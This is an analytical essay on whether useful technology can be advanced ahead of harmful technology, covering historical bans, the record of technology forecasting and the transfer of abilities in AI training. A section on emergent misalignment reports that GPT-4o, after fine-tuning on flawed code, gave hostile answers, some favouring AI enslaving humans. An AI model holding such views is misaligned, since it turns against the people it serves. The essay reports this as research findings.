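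Five well-known cases can't show how much each feature matters, and they leave out some clear failures. Recreational drugs are perhaps the worst example for supporters of differential technological development, because prohibition slowed useful work more than harmful work. Sandberg describes how it drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs while criminals kept inventing new ones and better ways to make them.

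### Did countries give up only what they didn't want?

Many successful bans concern technologies that few people wanted. Sandberg attributes the success of bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. A 1977 treaty forbids using the weather as a weapon, which armies still can't do reliably. Countries agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle, but interest in them seems to have been low.

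The world phased out CFCs even though they were widely used. In the mid-1980s it produced about a million tonnes of them a year, because they were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous in normal use. The phase-out would have been much harder without substitutes, but buyers wanted cold food and cool buildings, which other chemicals could provide. The restrictions also mattered, because they gave companies a reason to develop those substitutes.

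Nuclear weapons are better evidence against the objection. Some governments value them highly, as North Korea showed by enduring years of sanctions to get them. Yet Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps towards a bomb and then stopped. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, but it also offered South Korea military protection, which provided some of the security that a bomb would have. Countries can therefore give up a valuable technology, but it is much easier when they can get most of the benefit another way.

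### Which of these features does AI have?

AI is extremely valuable to companies and armies, and nothing else can do so many tasks as cheaply as a general-purpose model. A narrower model can replace it for some jobs, such as weather forecasting, but a company that wants one system for everything has no obvious substitute.

AI does depend on a scarce input, advanced chips. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of them, and chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make them. Nielsen reported in 2024 that people in the industry found ASML's lead surprisingly hard to copy and thought matching it might take well over a decade. The United States has used this bottleneck by pressing for limits on sales of the machines to China, and since 2022 it has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips. But commercial pressure works against such controls. In December 2025 President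 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed.

Chips are also a weaker bottleneck than enriched uranium. A country needs new material for every bomb, whereas a copied model runs on far fewer chips than its developer used for training. Methods spread even more easily. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model and explained how it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, so other developers could build on both. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption with export controls, and Sandberg attributes the controls' failure largely to how easily people could move code and algorithms.

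Inspectors could verify some aspects of AI development, such as the number of chips in large data centres. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but no comparable measurement separates a harmless training run from a dangerous one. Permitted and forbidden AI work also share more than knowledge, because training a model for one can improve its ability to do the other.

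AI therefore has a physical bottleneck, as nuclear weapons do, but useful AI work is as hard to separate from harmful work as it is in microbiology. Controls on chips and delays in training new models both slow useful and harmful abilities together. A restriction on a single use, such as the 2026 halt to AI cryptography research, involves no distinct material that inspectors could count.

A short pause like the one in 1974 may be more practical, because only a few companies can train the largest models. Sandberg also finds that businesses and academic researchers respond to bans more than criminals do, since they work openly and want to stay within the law. But AI developers have a great deal to lose from a pause, while the biologists who paused had no products to sell. The biologists could also name the experiments they wanted to stop, whereas AI developers may not know which training tasks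 will produce the ability that worries them.

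## How well have people foreseen the uses of a technology?

How well people can foresee a danger depends on what they are trying to forecast. People have a good record of forecasting how fast an existing technology will improve, a mixed record of forecasting when a new one will arrive, and a poor record of forecasting what it will be used for.

### How fast a technology improves

The best evidence on improvement comes from prices. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting method on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They started from a past year, assumed that the average yearly percentage change in cost over the previous five years would continue, and compared the forecast with what happened. They repeated this for every starting year the data allowed and for up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

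In their model, a technology's cost falls each year by its usual percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the shock left the cost. The shocks add up over time, and the usual percentage is itself only an estimate. The average squared error therefore grows roughly in proportion to:

τ + τ²/*m*

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to make the estimate. With five past changes, the typical error is about three times as large for a 20-year forecast as for a five-year one. The actual errors grew in roughly this way once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years.

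Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. At the rates that Farmer and Lafond estimated, the middle forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with 95 per cent of the probability between about 2 cents and $1.10. There is about a 5 per cent chance that panels will cost more than they did in 2013. Even a forecast this wide can help someone decide which substitute to fund, because the same method gives the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. If a rival cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and never got cheaper, panels would have an even chance of being cheaper than the rival after about 11 years.

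*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts of a technology's cost are only slightly better when they are based on how much of it people have made instead of how many years have passed. Faster-improving technologies also tend to be less predictable. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full record didn't show that they were clearly getting cheaper, but a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

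The method also requires past data. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, according to the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. The committee had no published series of earlier aircraft turbines to extrapolate from.

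### When a technology arrives

Many forecasts of when a technology will arrive are too vague to score. For example, almost any outcome could confirm a claim that robots will become more important. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a study that kept only forecasts that specified a technology, event and time frame, and used 2,016 documents to check whether the events had occurred.

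In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared nine features of old forecasts and found that only the forecaster's method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Numerical methods did better than expert judgement, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. These forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so they showed no general bias that a funder could correct by adding a few years.

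Early and late forecasting errors don't cancel out for a funder of safeguards. Suppose a safeguard and a danger are expected on the same day. The safeguard arrives on time, but the danger is equally likely to come a year early or a year late. Early arrival causes 12 months of exposure and late arrival causes none, so the expected exposure is six months even though the forecast was right on average.

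In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000, including two-way pocket phones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the 100 good and timely. In computers and communication, however, about 80 per cent were correct. A likely reason is that chips improved at a steady rate for decades, so forecasters in that field could rely on the kind of trend that Farmer and Lafond studied.

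The 80 per cent is the share of Kahn and Wiener's computing predictions that came true. A funder worried about surprises needs to know what share of the computing innovations that came about had been predicted, which is hard to calculate because nobody has a complete list of innovations. Predicting a device also doesn't mean predicting its uses. Nobody could have learned from the entry on pocket phones that insurgents would use them to set off roadside bombs.

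### Why inventors misjudge uses

Rosenberg argues that people often fail to see what an invention is for even after it works. Charles Townes, a physicist who helped invent the laser, recalled that lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent it because light waves had never been important in communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. In 1988 the first one to use lasers and glass fibres could carry 40,000.

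People have failed to foresee uses of new technologies partly because many inventions depend on a second invention. A laser, for example, was little use to a telephone company without good glass fibres, which didn't exist yet. Most inventions also start out crude. The first electronic computers filled a room and used thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. The common view that the world would need only a few of them was reasonable for those machines, but forecasters wrongly assumed that computers would stay like that.

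People also tend to think of a new technology as an addition to the old one. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where nobody could lay a wire, such as between ships and the shore. When someone proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Inventors also usually begin with a narrow problem. The steam engine was at first a pump for flooded mines, and it needed decades of improvement before it could drive trains and ships.

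Rosenberg says "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty" for people's failure to foresee a technology's uses. Someone uncertain about a horse race can put odds on each horse, but a telephone company's lawyer in the 1950s had no list of the laser's future uses to put odds on.

He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he chose cases in which people were wrong. Even with the laser, some people foresaw its use in communication while others in the same organisation dismissed it, so a funder in 1958 would have had to know which of them to believe. The patent that Townes and Arthur Schawlow received in 1960 was titled "Masers and Maser Communications System", so the inventors evidently had communication in mind. In 1966 the engineers Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that sufficiently pure glass fibres could carry telephone traffic, and AT&T was running field trials about ten years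 later.

Funders can also get some warning when a harmful use depends on a second invention. If the use is impractical only because a component is missing or too expensive, they can watch for that component to become available or cheaper. This works for uses that someone has already imagined.

David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, but he didn't think better prediction would solve this dilemma. Genus and Stirling say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes. A system of many small units leaves more choices than one that depends on a few large units and expensive, specialised infrastructure. He also thought people could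 avoid big mistakes by studying similar decisions, even when they knew little about the new technology.

This advice suits power stations, which a country can close, better than it suits published knowledge.

### Could a reviewer have foreseen the danger?

Australian scientists altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make an infectious contraceptive to control pest mice. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* recounts that the virus instead killed the mice, including some that were naturally resistant and some recently vaccinated. The result alarmed many people when it was published in February 2001. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that terrorists might apply the finding to a virus that infects people. *Dual-use decision making* treats the experiment as the moment when policymakers became aware of the dual-use problem in biology.

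Two committees had reviewed the project in advance, one at the scientists' research agency and one that advised the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the scientists had raised the possibility that the virus would weaken the immune system and kill the mice, but said this was unlikely because earlier mice had been resistant. Ron Jackson, one of the scientists, recalled that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. He also pointed out that four earlier papers had reported a similar effect in a related animal virus.

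A competent reviewer could have foreseen a deadlier mouse virus, since the applicants did. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001) said at the time that the deaths were unsurprising given what scientists knew about immunology. The failure of vaccination was harder to foresee, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* considers it among the most surprising findings. But the committees didn't need to predict that failure to ask what a hostile reader might learn if the virus turned out to be lethal. They seem to have considered only whether the work was safe inside the laboratory.

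Seeing the danger might not have changed the outcome. Before publication, the scientists consulted two leading smallpox experts, who understood the implications for biological defence and saw no reason to suppress the results. The Australian government didn't object either, because the work hadn't broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

In the second case, an American company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used an AI model to propose molecules that might become medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked the company to talk about how people could misuse such tools. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that the company's scientists tried using the model to design toxic molecules. It produced designs for deadly molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug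 discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The scientists didn't make any of the molecules, and making a chemical weapon would also require ingredients, equipment and skill.

This danger was easier to foresee than the failure of the mousepox vaccine. Toxicity is a central concern in drug development, so a reviewer who asked whether an attacker might want the same knowledge would quickly have seen that one might. Yet Urbina and colleagues wrote that the thought had never struck them before the invitation. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described the paper as a "wake-up call" for the industry. The company's scientists had all the expertise they needed to answer the question, but nobody had asked them. A funder can easily do so by requiring applicants to answer it.

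Both dangers were closer to the original work than telephone calls were to the laser, because neither depended on a second invention or a new kind of customer. But two well-known cases can't show how often reviewers would succeed, partly because such cases leave out any danger that nobody has noticed.

Reviewers who look harder for danger will also raise more false alarms. Suppose that 5 projects in 1,000 are seriously dangerous, and that a reviewer catches four of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The reviewer flags about 104 projects, of which 100 are harmless. This could still be worthwhile if a flag leads to a conversation and a few changes to the project. But if every flag led to a ban or a two-year delay, as sometimes happened with research on dangerous pathogens, the review would block or delay about 100 harmless projects in order to catch four dangerous ones.

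### Are forecasts getting better?

AI has recently become very good at some kinds of forecasting. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The system from Mantic, a London company, beat all 676 human entrants, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). Luck still affects the exact order. The leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows Mantic in fifth place on 20 August, before the contest ended, behind two other bots and two people.

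Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average difference per question, which is negative when the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
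| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is effectively a tie, because two equally good teams would differ by chance by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Most bots were much worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The copier line* found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the price they were shown. Some of the measured skill may therefore come from copying the market price.

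### From months to years

Questions in these contests usually resolve within months. In the spring, for example, entrants had to estimate how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Eclibra reports that questions on ForecastBench extend at most one year ahead.

There are two reasons to doubt that the same skill extends to uses that are years away. A forecaster who answers a hundred questions this spring can learn from the mistakes by summer, while someone who makes ten-year forecasts has to wait ten years. Small errors also compound when a use depends on several developments. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five independent developments an 80 per cent chance of happening in time, which implies a chance of about 33 per cent that all five do. If the true chance of each is 70 per cent, the chance of all five is about 17 per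 cent, so overestimating each by ten percentage points nearly doubles the final estimate.

Forecasting contests also supply the questions. Metaculus has already decided that Tesla's deliveries are worth asking about, so the forecaster only has to estimate the number. Bell's patent lawyers had to think of possible uses themselves, and optical telephone cables didn't occur to them. AI systems might turn out to be good at thinking of uses too. A model that has read widely in both chemistry and military history could suggest misuses that a drug company's staff would never consider. Urbina and colleagues needed only a prompt from outside to think of one.

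Nobody yet knows how well AI can forecast a technology's uses over the long term, and it is hard to find out quickly. Researchers can't test a current model on a technology from 2006, because the model's training data already covers how that technology was later used. They would need a model trained only on text written before then, which would probably be weaker because it had less training data.

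Short-range forecasts are still useful to a funder that can change its plans every year. If forecasters think a dangerous use is likely within 12 months, the funder can stop supporting research that would bring it closer and pay for faster repairs. But a warning one year ahead is too late for an electricity company that needs three years to replace its equipment.

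## How do abilities transfer between domains in AI models?

Training a model on mathematics may also make it better at programming or worse at following instructions. Researchers understand roughly why, but they can't yet predict these side effects from a description of what the model is trained on. A funder needs to know the side effects to estimate the spillover ratio.

### Why training on one task can improve another

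Transfer starts in pretraining. The model uses the same parameters to predict text on every subject, so an internal calculation that helps with many kinds of text reduces its errors more than one that helps with a single kind. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of these calculations. They found that the same part of the network was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and when it predicted the publication year of a journal volume, which requires adding the volume number to the journal's starting year. Nobody had trained the model to connect these two tasks. If later training improves one of these internal patterns, which researchers call representations, every task that relies on it may improve too.

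General working habits also carry over. Long maths problems and long programs both have to be broken into steps, and in both it helps to notice a mistake and go back, so a model that learns to check its sums can check a program too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared a model's choice of words before and after reinforcement learning on maths. The words that shifted included logical connectives such as "But" and "So", which people use when they change course or draw a conclusion.

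Reinforcement learning can also bring out abilities that a model already has but seldom uses. The model must succeed occasionally, because training reinforces successful attempts. If it solves a problem in 5 attempts out of 100, training can raise that rate a great deal, but it learns very little from a problem it never solves.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide good evidence that training in one domain can improve a model's performance in another. They used reinforcement learning to train a small pretrained model on only 5,000 competition maths problems. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, although the problems included almost no programming. They trained another copy on ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score how much people would like each answer. That copy reached 82.3 per cent on the programming test and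 nearly matched the first copy on a maths test, with 79.2 per cent against 79.8. Most of its gains in maths and programming came within the first 1,000 chat requests. A model could hardly learn to program from so few requests, so it had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

A simpler explanation is that the model only learned to format its answers as required. Yin and colleagues checked this on the maths test. Before training, only 1.8 per cent of answers were badly formatted, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent after training. Formatting could still explain part of the larger gain in programming.

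It is also unclear how much of the ability the original model already had. On 90 hard competition problems, the trained models still did better than the original when each had 32 attempts per problem, so training did more than help the model choose answers it would have found within those attempts anyway. But in 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that original models often overtook their trained versions when both had hundreds of attempts, as one would expect if training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable.

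### Why the average is predictable

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The average loss falls along a smooth curve as models and their training data grow. Researchers at DeepMind described the curve in 2022 with a power law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the average loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β by training many smaller models. DeepMind estimated α at 0.34, so using ten times as many parameters makes the second term about 54 per cent smaller. Developers can use the curve to predict an expensive model's loss before training it.

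The curve is smooth partly because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. At some point in training, a model may improve suddenly at chess notation, slowly at French and not at all at chemistry, and these differences mostly average out. But the average can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose that one fragment of text in 100,000 is about finding flaws in software, and the loss on those fragments drops from 3 to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.00002, too little to notice.

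Scores on particular tasks are also harder to predict because many tasks require several steps to go right. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with the same independent probability, small gains per step can have very different effects on the whole task.

| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
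| 99% | 90.4% |

In a task with many steps, raising the success rate per step from 60 to 70 per cent hardly changes the final score, but raising it from 90 to 99 per cent makes an unreliable tool dependable.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other tasks, scores got worse as the loss fell, improved and then got worse, stayed flat and then rose sharply, or showed a very noisy trend or none at all.

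The trend can also depend on who runs the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks and showed three on which the trends differed. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups used some of the same training text, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

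The 39 per cent figure may be too pessimistic for today's largest models. The models in these studies were small, and scores barely better than guessing tend to be noisy. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods might make task scores easier to predict. But developers make these forecasts from small models because the large one doesn't exist yet, so anyone who wants a warning before training starts still faces this difficulty.

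### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller models lack. Nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could do almost no arithmetic, but the version with 13 billion scored much higher.

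Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so it hides gradual progress, as the ten-step task did. When they gave credit for nearly right answers, the same kind of model improved smoothly. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

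Later work showed that each side was partly right. According to Lourie and colleagues, some jumps in ability disappear under a different measure, but other abilities remain "stubbornly emergent". The dispute also matters less for misuse than it seems to. An all-or-nothing score is often the right one there because, for example, a program that almost breaks into a hospital's network does no damage.

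Schaeffer's argument is more useful as advice on how to anticipate new abilities. An evaluator who measures success on single steps can see an ability coming while success on the whole task is still close to zero, but only for tasks that someone has already thought of and divided into steps.

### The common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

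Researchers often summarise this pattern with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that one component explained 71 per cent of the variance among 26 chat models on 12 tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, got 79 per cent for 96 model versions on a newer set of 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent. The equivalent figure for sets of human intelligence tests is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

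The exact share depends on the tests and the method. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates the share at about half for a wider range of recent tests. Principal-component analysis also treats all variation as shared, including measurement errors (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

Epoch AI uses this regularity to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability using 41 tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which gives each model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty. A model whose capability is far below a test's difficulty does no better than guessing, and a model far above it gets nearly full marks. In between, the score rises along an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI finds that some of these curves are much steeper than others,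 so steady progress in general capability can look like a jump on a particular test.

### What a high share of variance means

Suppose three successive models score 20, 40 and 60 on a maths test, and the same on a hacking test. One component explains 100 per cent of the variance. The developer could have produced these same scores by training the models only on maths, with hacking improving through transfer, or by training each model separately on maths and hacking, with no transfer at all.

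The two cases give different results only when the developer changes the training. If the next model gets the usual extra training in maths but none in hacking, it scores 80 on both tests in the first case, while in the second it scores 80 on maths and stays at 60 on hacking.

Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. Differential technological development would be much easier in the contingent world, where a developer could avoid a dangerous ability by not paying for it. In the deep world, a developer could only choose whether to improve the model at everything.

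A high share of variance does justify guessing a model's score on a test it hasn't taken, provided that developers carry on much as before. Zhu tried this with four tests based on paid work and the use of software tools, leaving out one at a time. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation on the missing test. Using several factors instead of one raised this to 81 per cent in the best-performing type of analysis. The plain average was still typically off by almost half a standard deviation, which is nine or ten points on a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

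Progress over time also inflates the common factor, because newer models usually have more computing power, better data and better training methods, and so beat older ones at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, the main factor closely followed the models' release dates. Removing the effect of the date cut the factor's share of the variation that the tests had in common from 75 to 60 per cent, although a fall of that size could be due to chance in a sample of 96. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the main component's share fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That would suggest growing specialisation, but the later group contains only four models.

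Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because several Claude models scored highest on it. Models with a high score were relatively good at operating software and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. This is a little evidence for the contingent world, though the component was only borderline significant.

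The common factor also complicates funding AI safety. Ren and colleagues examined two popular tests of how well a chat model's answers match human preferences, which many developers treated as measures of alignment. Scores on these tests correlated with general capability at 0.79 and 0.62. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the alignment tests tracked capability about as closely as another capability test would. A funder who pays for higher scores on such a test may mostly be paying for a more capable model.

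This doesn't prove that alignment research speeds up capabilities, for the same reason that the maths and hacking scores don't prove transfer. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. But Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety tests would be distinct from capability, so a funder has to measure each test's correlation with capability.

### What happens when researchers train on one subject

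Only experiments can distinguish the two possibilities, because researchers can change the training in one subject and then test the others. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on maths improved greatly at programming but less at conversation. Its win rate in a comparison of chat answers rose from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent, while the copy trained on chat reached 61.2 per cent. Chat training improved maths and programming almost as much as maths training did.

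The training method can affect transfer more than the subject does. Huan and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, while another was trained by reinforcement learning based on whether its own answers were correct. The table compares the reinforcement-learning copy with whichever imitation copy did better at maths.

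| Test (scores in per cent) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at maths and planning. But imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues found that imitation also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words more than reinforcement learning did. This is probably because imitation pushes the model towards someone else's text word by word, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. A funder who knew only that a project would train a model on these maths problems could not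 have predicted whether the model would get better or worse at programming.

Gains from reinforcement learning don't always transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others. Transfer between maths and programming was strong, and models trained only on programming improved by 15.4 points in maths. But models trained on maths, programming or both gained nothing on average in a group of subjects that included law, medicine and finance.

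These models came from different developers using different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on maths, one on programming and one on questions that depend on knowledge. None improved significantly overall outside its own field, although the maths copy did get better at programming.

Other experiments also found uneven transfer. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at programming. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1 per cent and geometry by 22.3 per cent. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8 per cent, even though the models did poorly at the games themselves.

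The results may differ partly because the models had different starting points. Yin and Huan mainly trained models fresh from pretraining, whereas Hu's models had already had further training. The first round of reinforcement learning might bring out general habits, such as checking work, while later rounds add narrower skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* provides evidence against this explanation. It found that training on programming helped a model that had already learned to follow instructions with most other subjects, but had different effects on a model that hadn't.

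All of these experiments used fairly small models, and most trained them on one subject at a time. Leading developers train much larger models on many subjects together, which makes transfer harder for outsiders to detect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers a hint about transfer in these larger models. It found, mainly from maths and programming results, that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

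On balance, the evidence suggests that abilities transfer unevenly, and fairly strongly between tasks that require similar reasoning, most often between maths and programming. None of these experiments measured hacking or code-breaking, but both depend heavily on those two subjects. It would therefore be difficult for a funder to improve AI models' maths without also improving these dangerous abilities.

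### Uneven abilities and time horizons

The abilities of leading models are also very uneven by human standards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this unevenness. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates each model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

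According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time horizons in other fields have grown similarly but from very different levels. In an early comparison from 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter than those for software or competition maths. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

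A hundredfold gap between two abilities is between six and seven doublings. If both double every seven months, the weaker one reaches the stronger one's present level in almost four years. If both double every 3.6 months, it takes about two years. An ability that looks harmless today may therefore be only a few years behind a much stronger one.

Unevenness doesn't by itself show that transfer is weak, because two abilities can rise together from different starting points. We would expect similar growth rates if the abilities shared a cause, but also if developers were investing in every field at once.

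### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training in one domain can change a model's behavior in others, as well as its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after developers trained them to write insecure code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, about 20 per cent of the model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to coding were harmful or hostile, including some in favour of AI enslaving humanity. GPT-4o without this training gave no such answers to the same questions.

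Betley and colleagues then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the same effect, even though the code was still insecure. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code. In later work that supports this, OpenAI researchers found that the harmful training strengthened an internal pattern also active on text about morally dubious characters, and that a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

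Emergent misalignment is a more worrying kind of transfer than a gain in algebra, because the side effect is not obviously related to the task. A reviewer could guess that maths training would help with programming, but would have had little reason to test a coding model's views on humanity. The change also depended on the wording around the code, so a list of the subjects in the training data would not have revealed it. Bengio and colleagues say it is still uncertain how features of training data produce new abilities and behaviours, which also makes it harder to prevent a dangerous ability by removing knowledge from the data.

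### What can people predict?

| What someone wants to predict | How well they can do it | Main reason for error |
|---|---|---|
| A model's overall level | Fairly well over a year or so | Developers find better methods |
| The order in which abilities arrive | Roughly, for abilities with tests | Developers have different priorities |
| The date of a specific ability | Poorly | Task scores and time horizons are imprecise |
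| The size of a jump | Hardly at all | Nobody can test a model before it exists |

The overall level of ability is the easiest to predict because it averages over many abilities. The best models gained about 0.6 points a year on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast based on such a trend goes wrong when developers change their methods, as they did in 2024. But in Epoch AI's simulations, its index detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, so a forecaster could correct the mistake fairly soon.

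The difficulty ratings in Epoch AI's index also suggest roughly the order in which abilities will arrive, since models should master easier tests before harder ones. The order can differ between developers. For example, a company that concentrates on coding agents may develop two abilities in the opposite order from a competitor.

Forecast dates are much less certain. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings, which is 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. If researchers are this unsure how capable an existing model is, they can hardly predict the month when a future one will acquire a particular skill.

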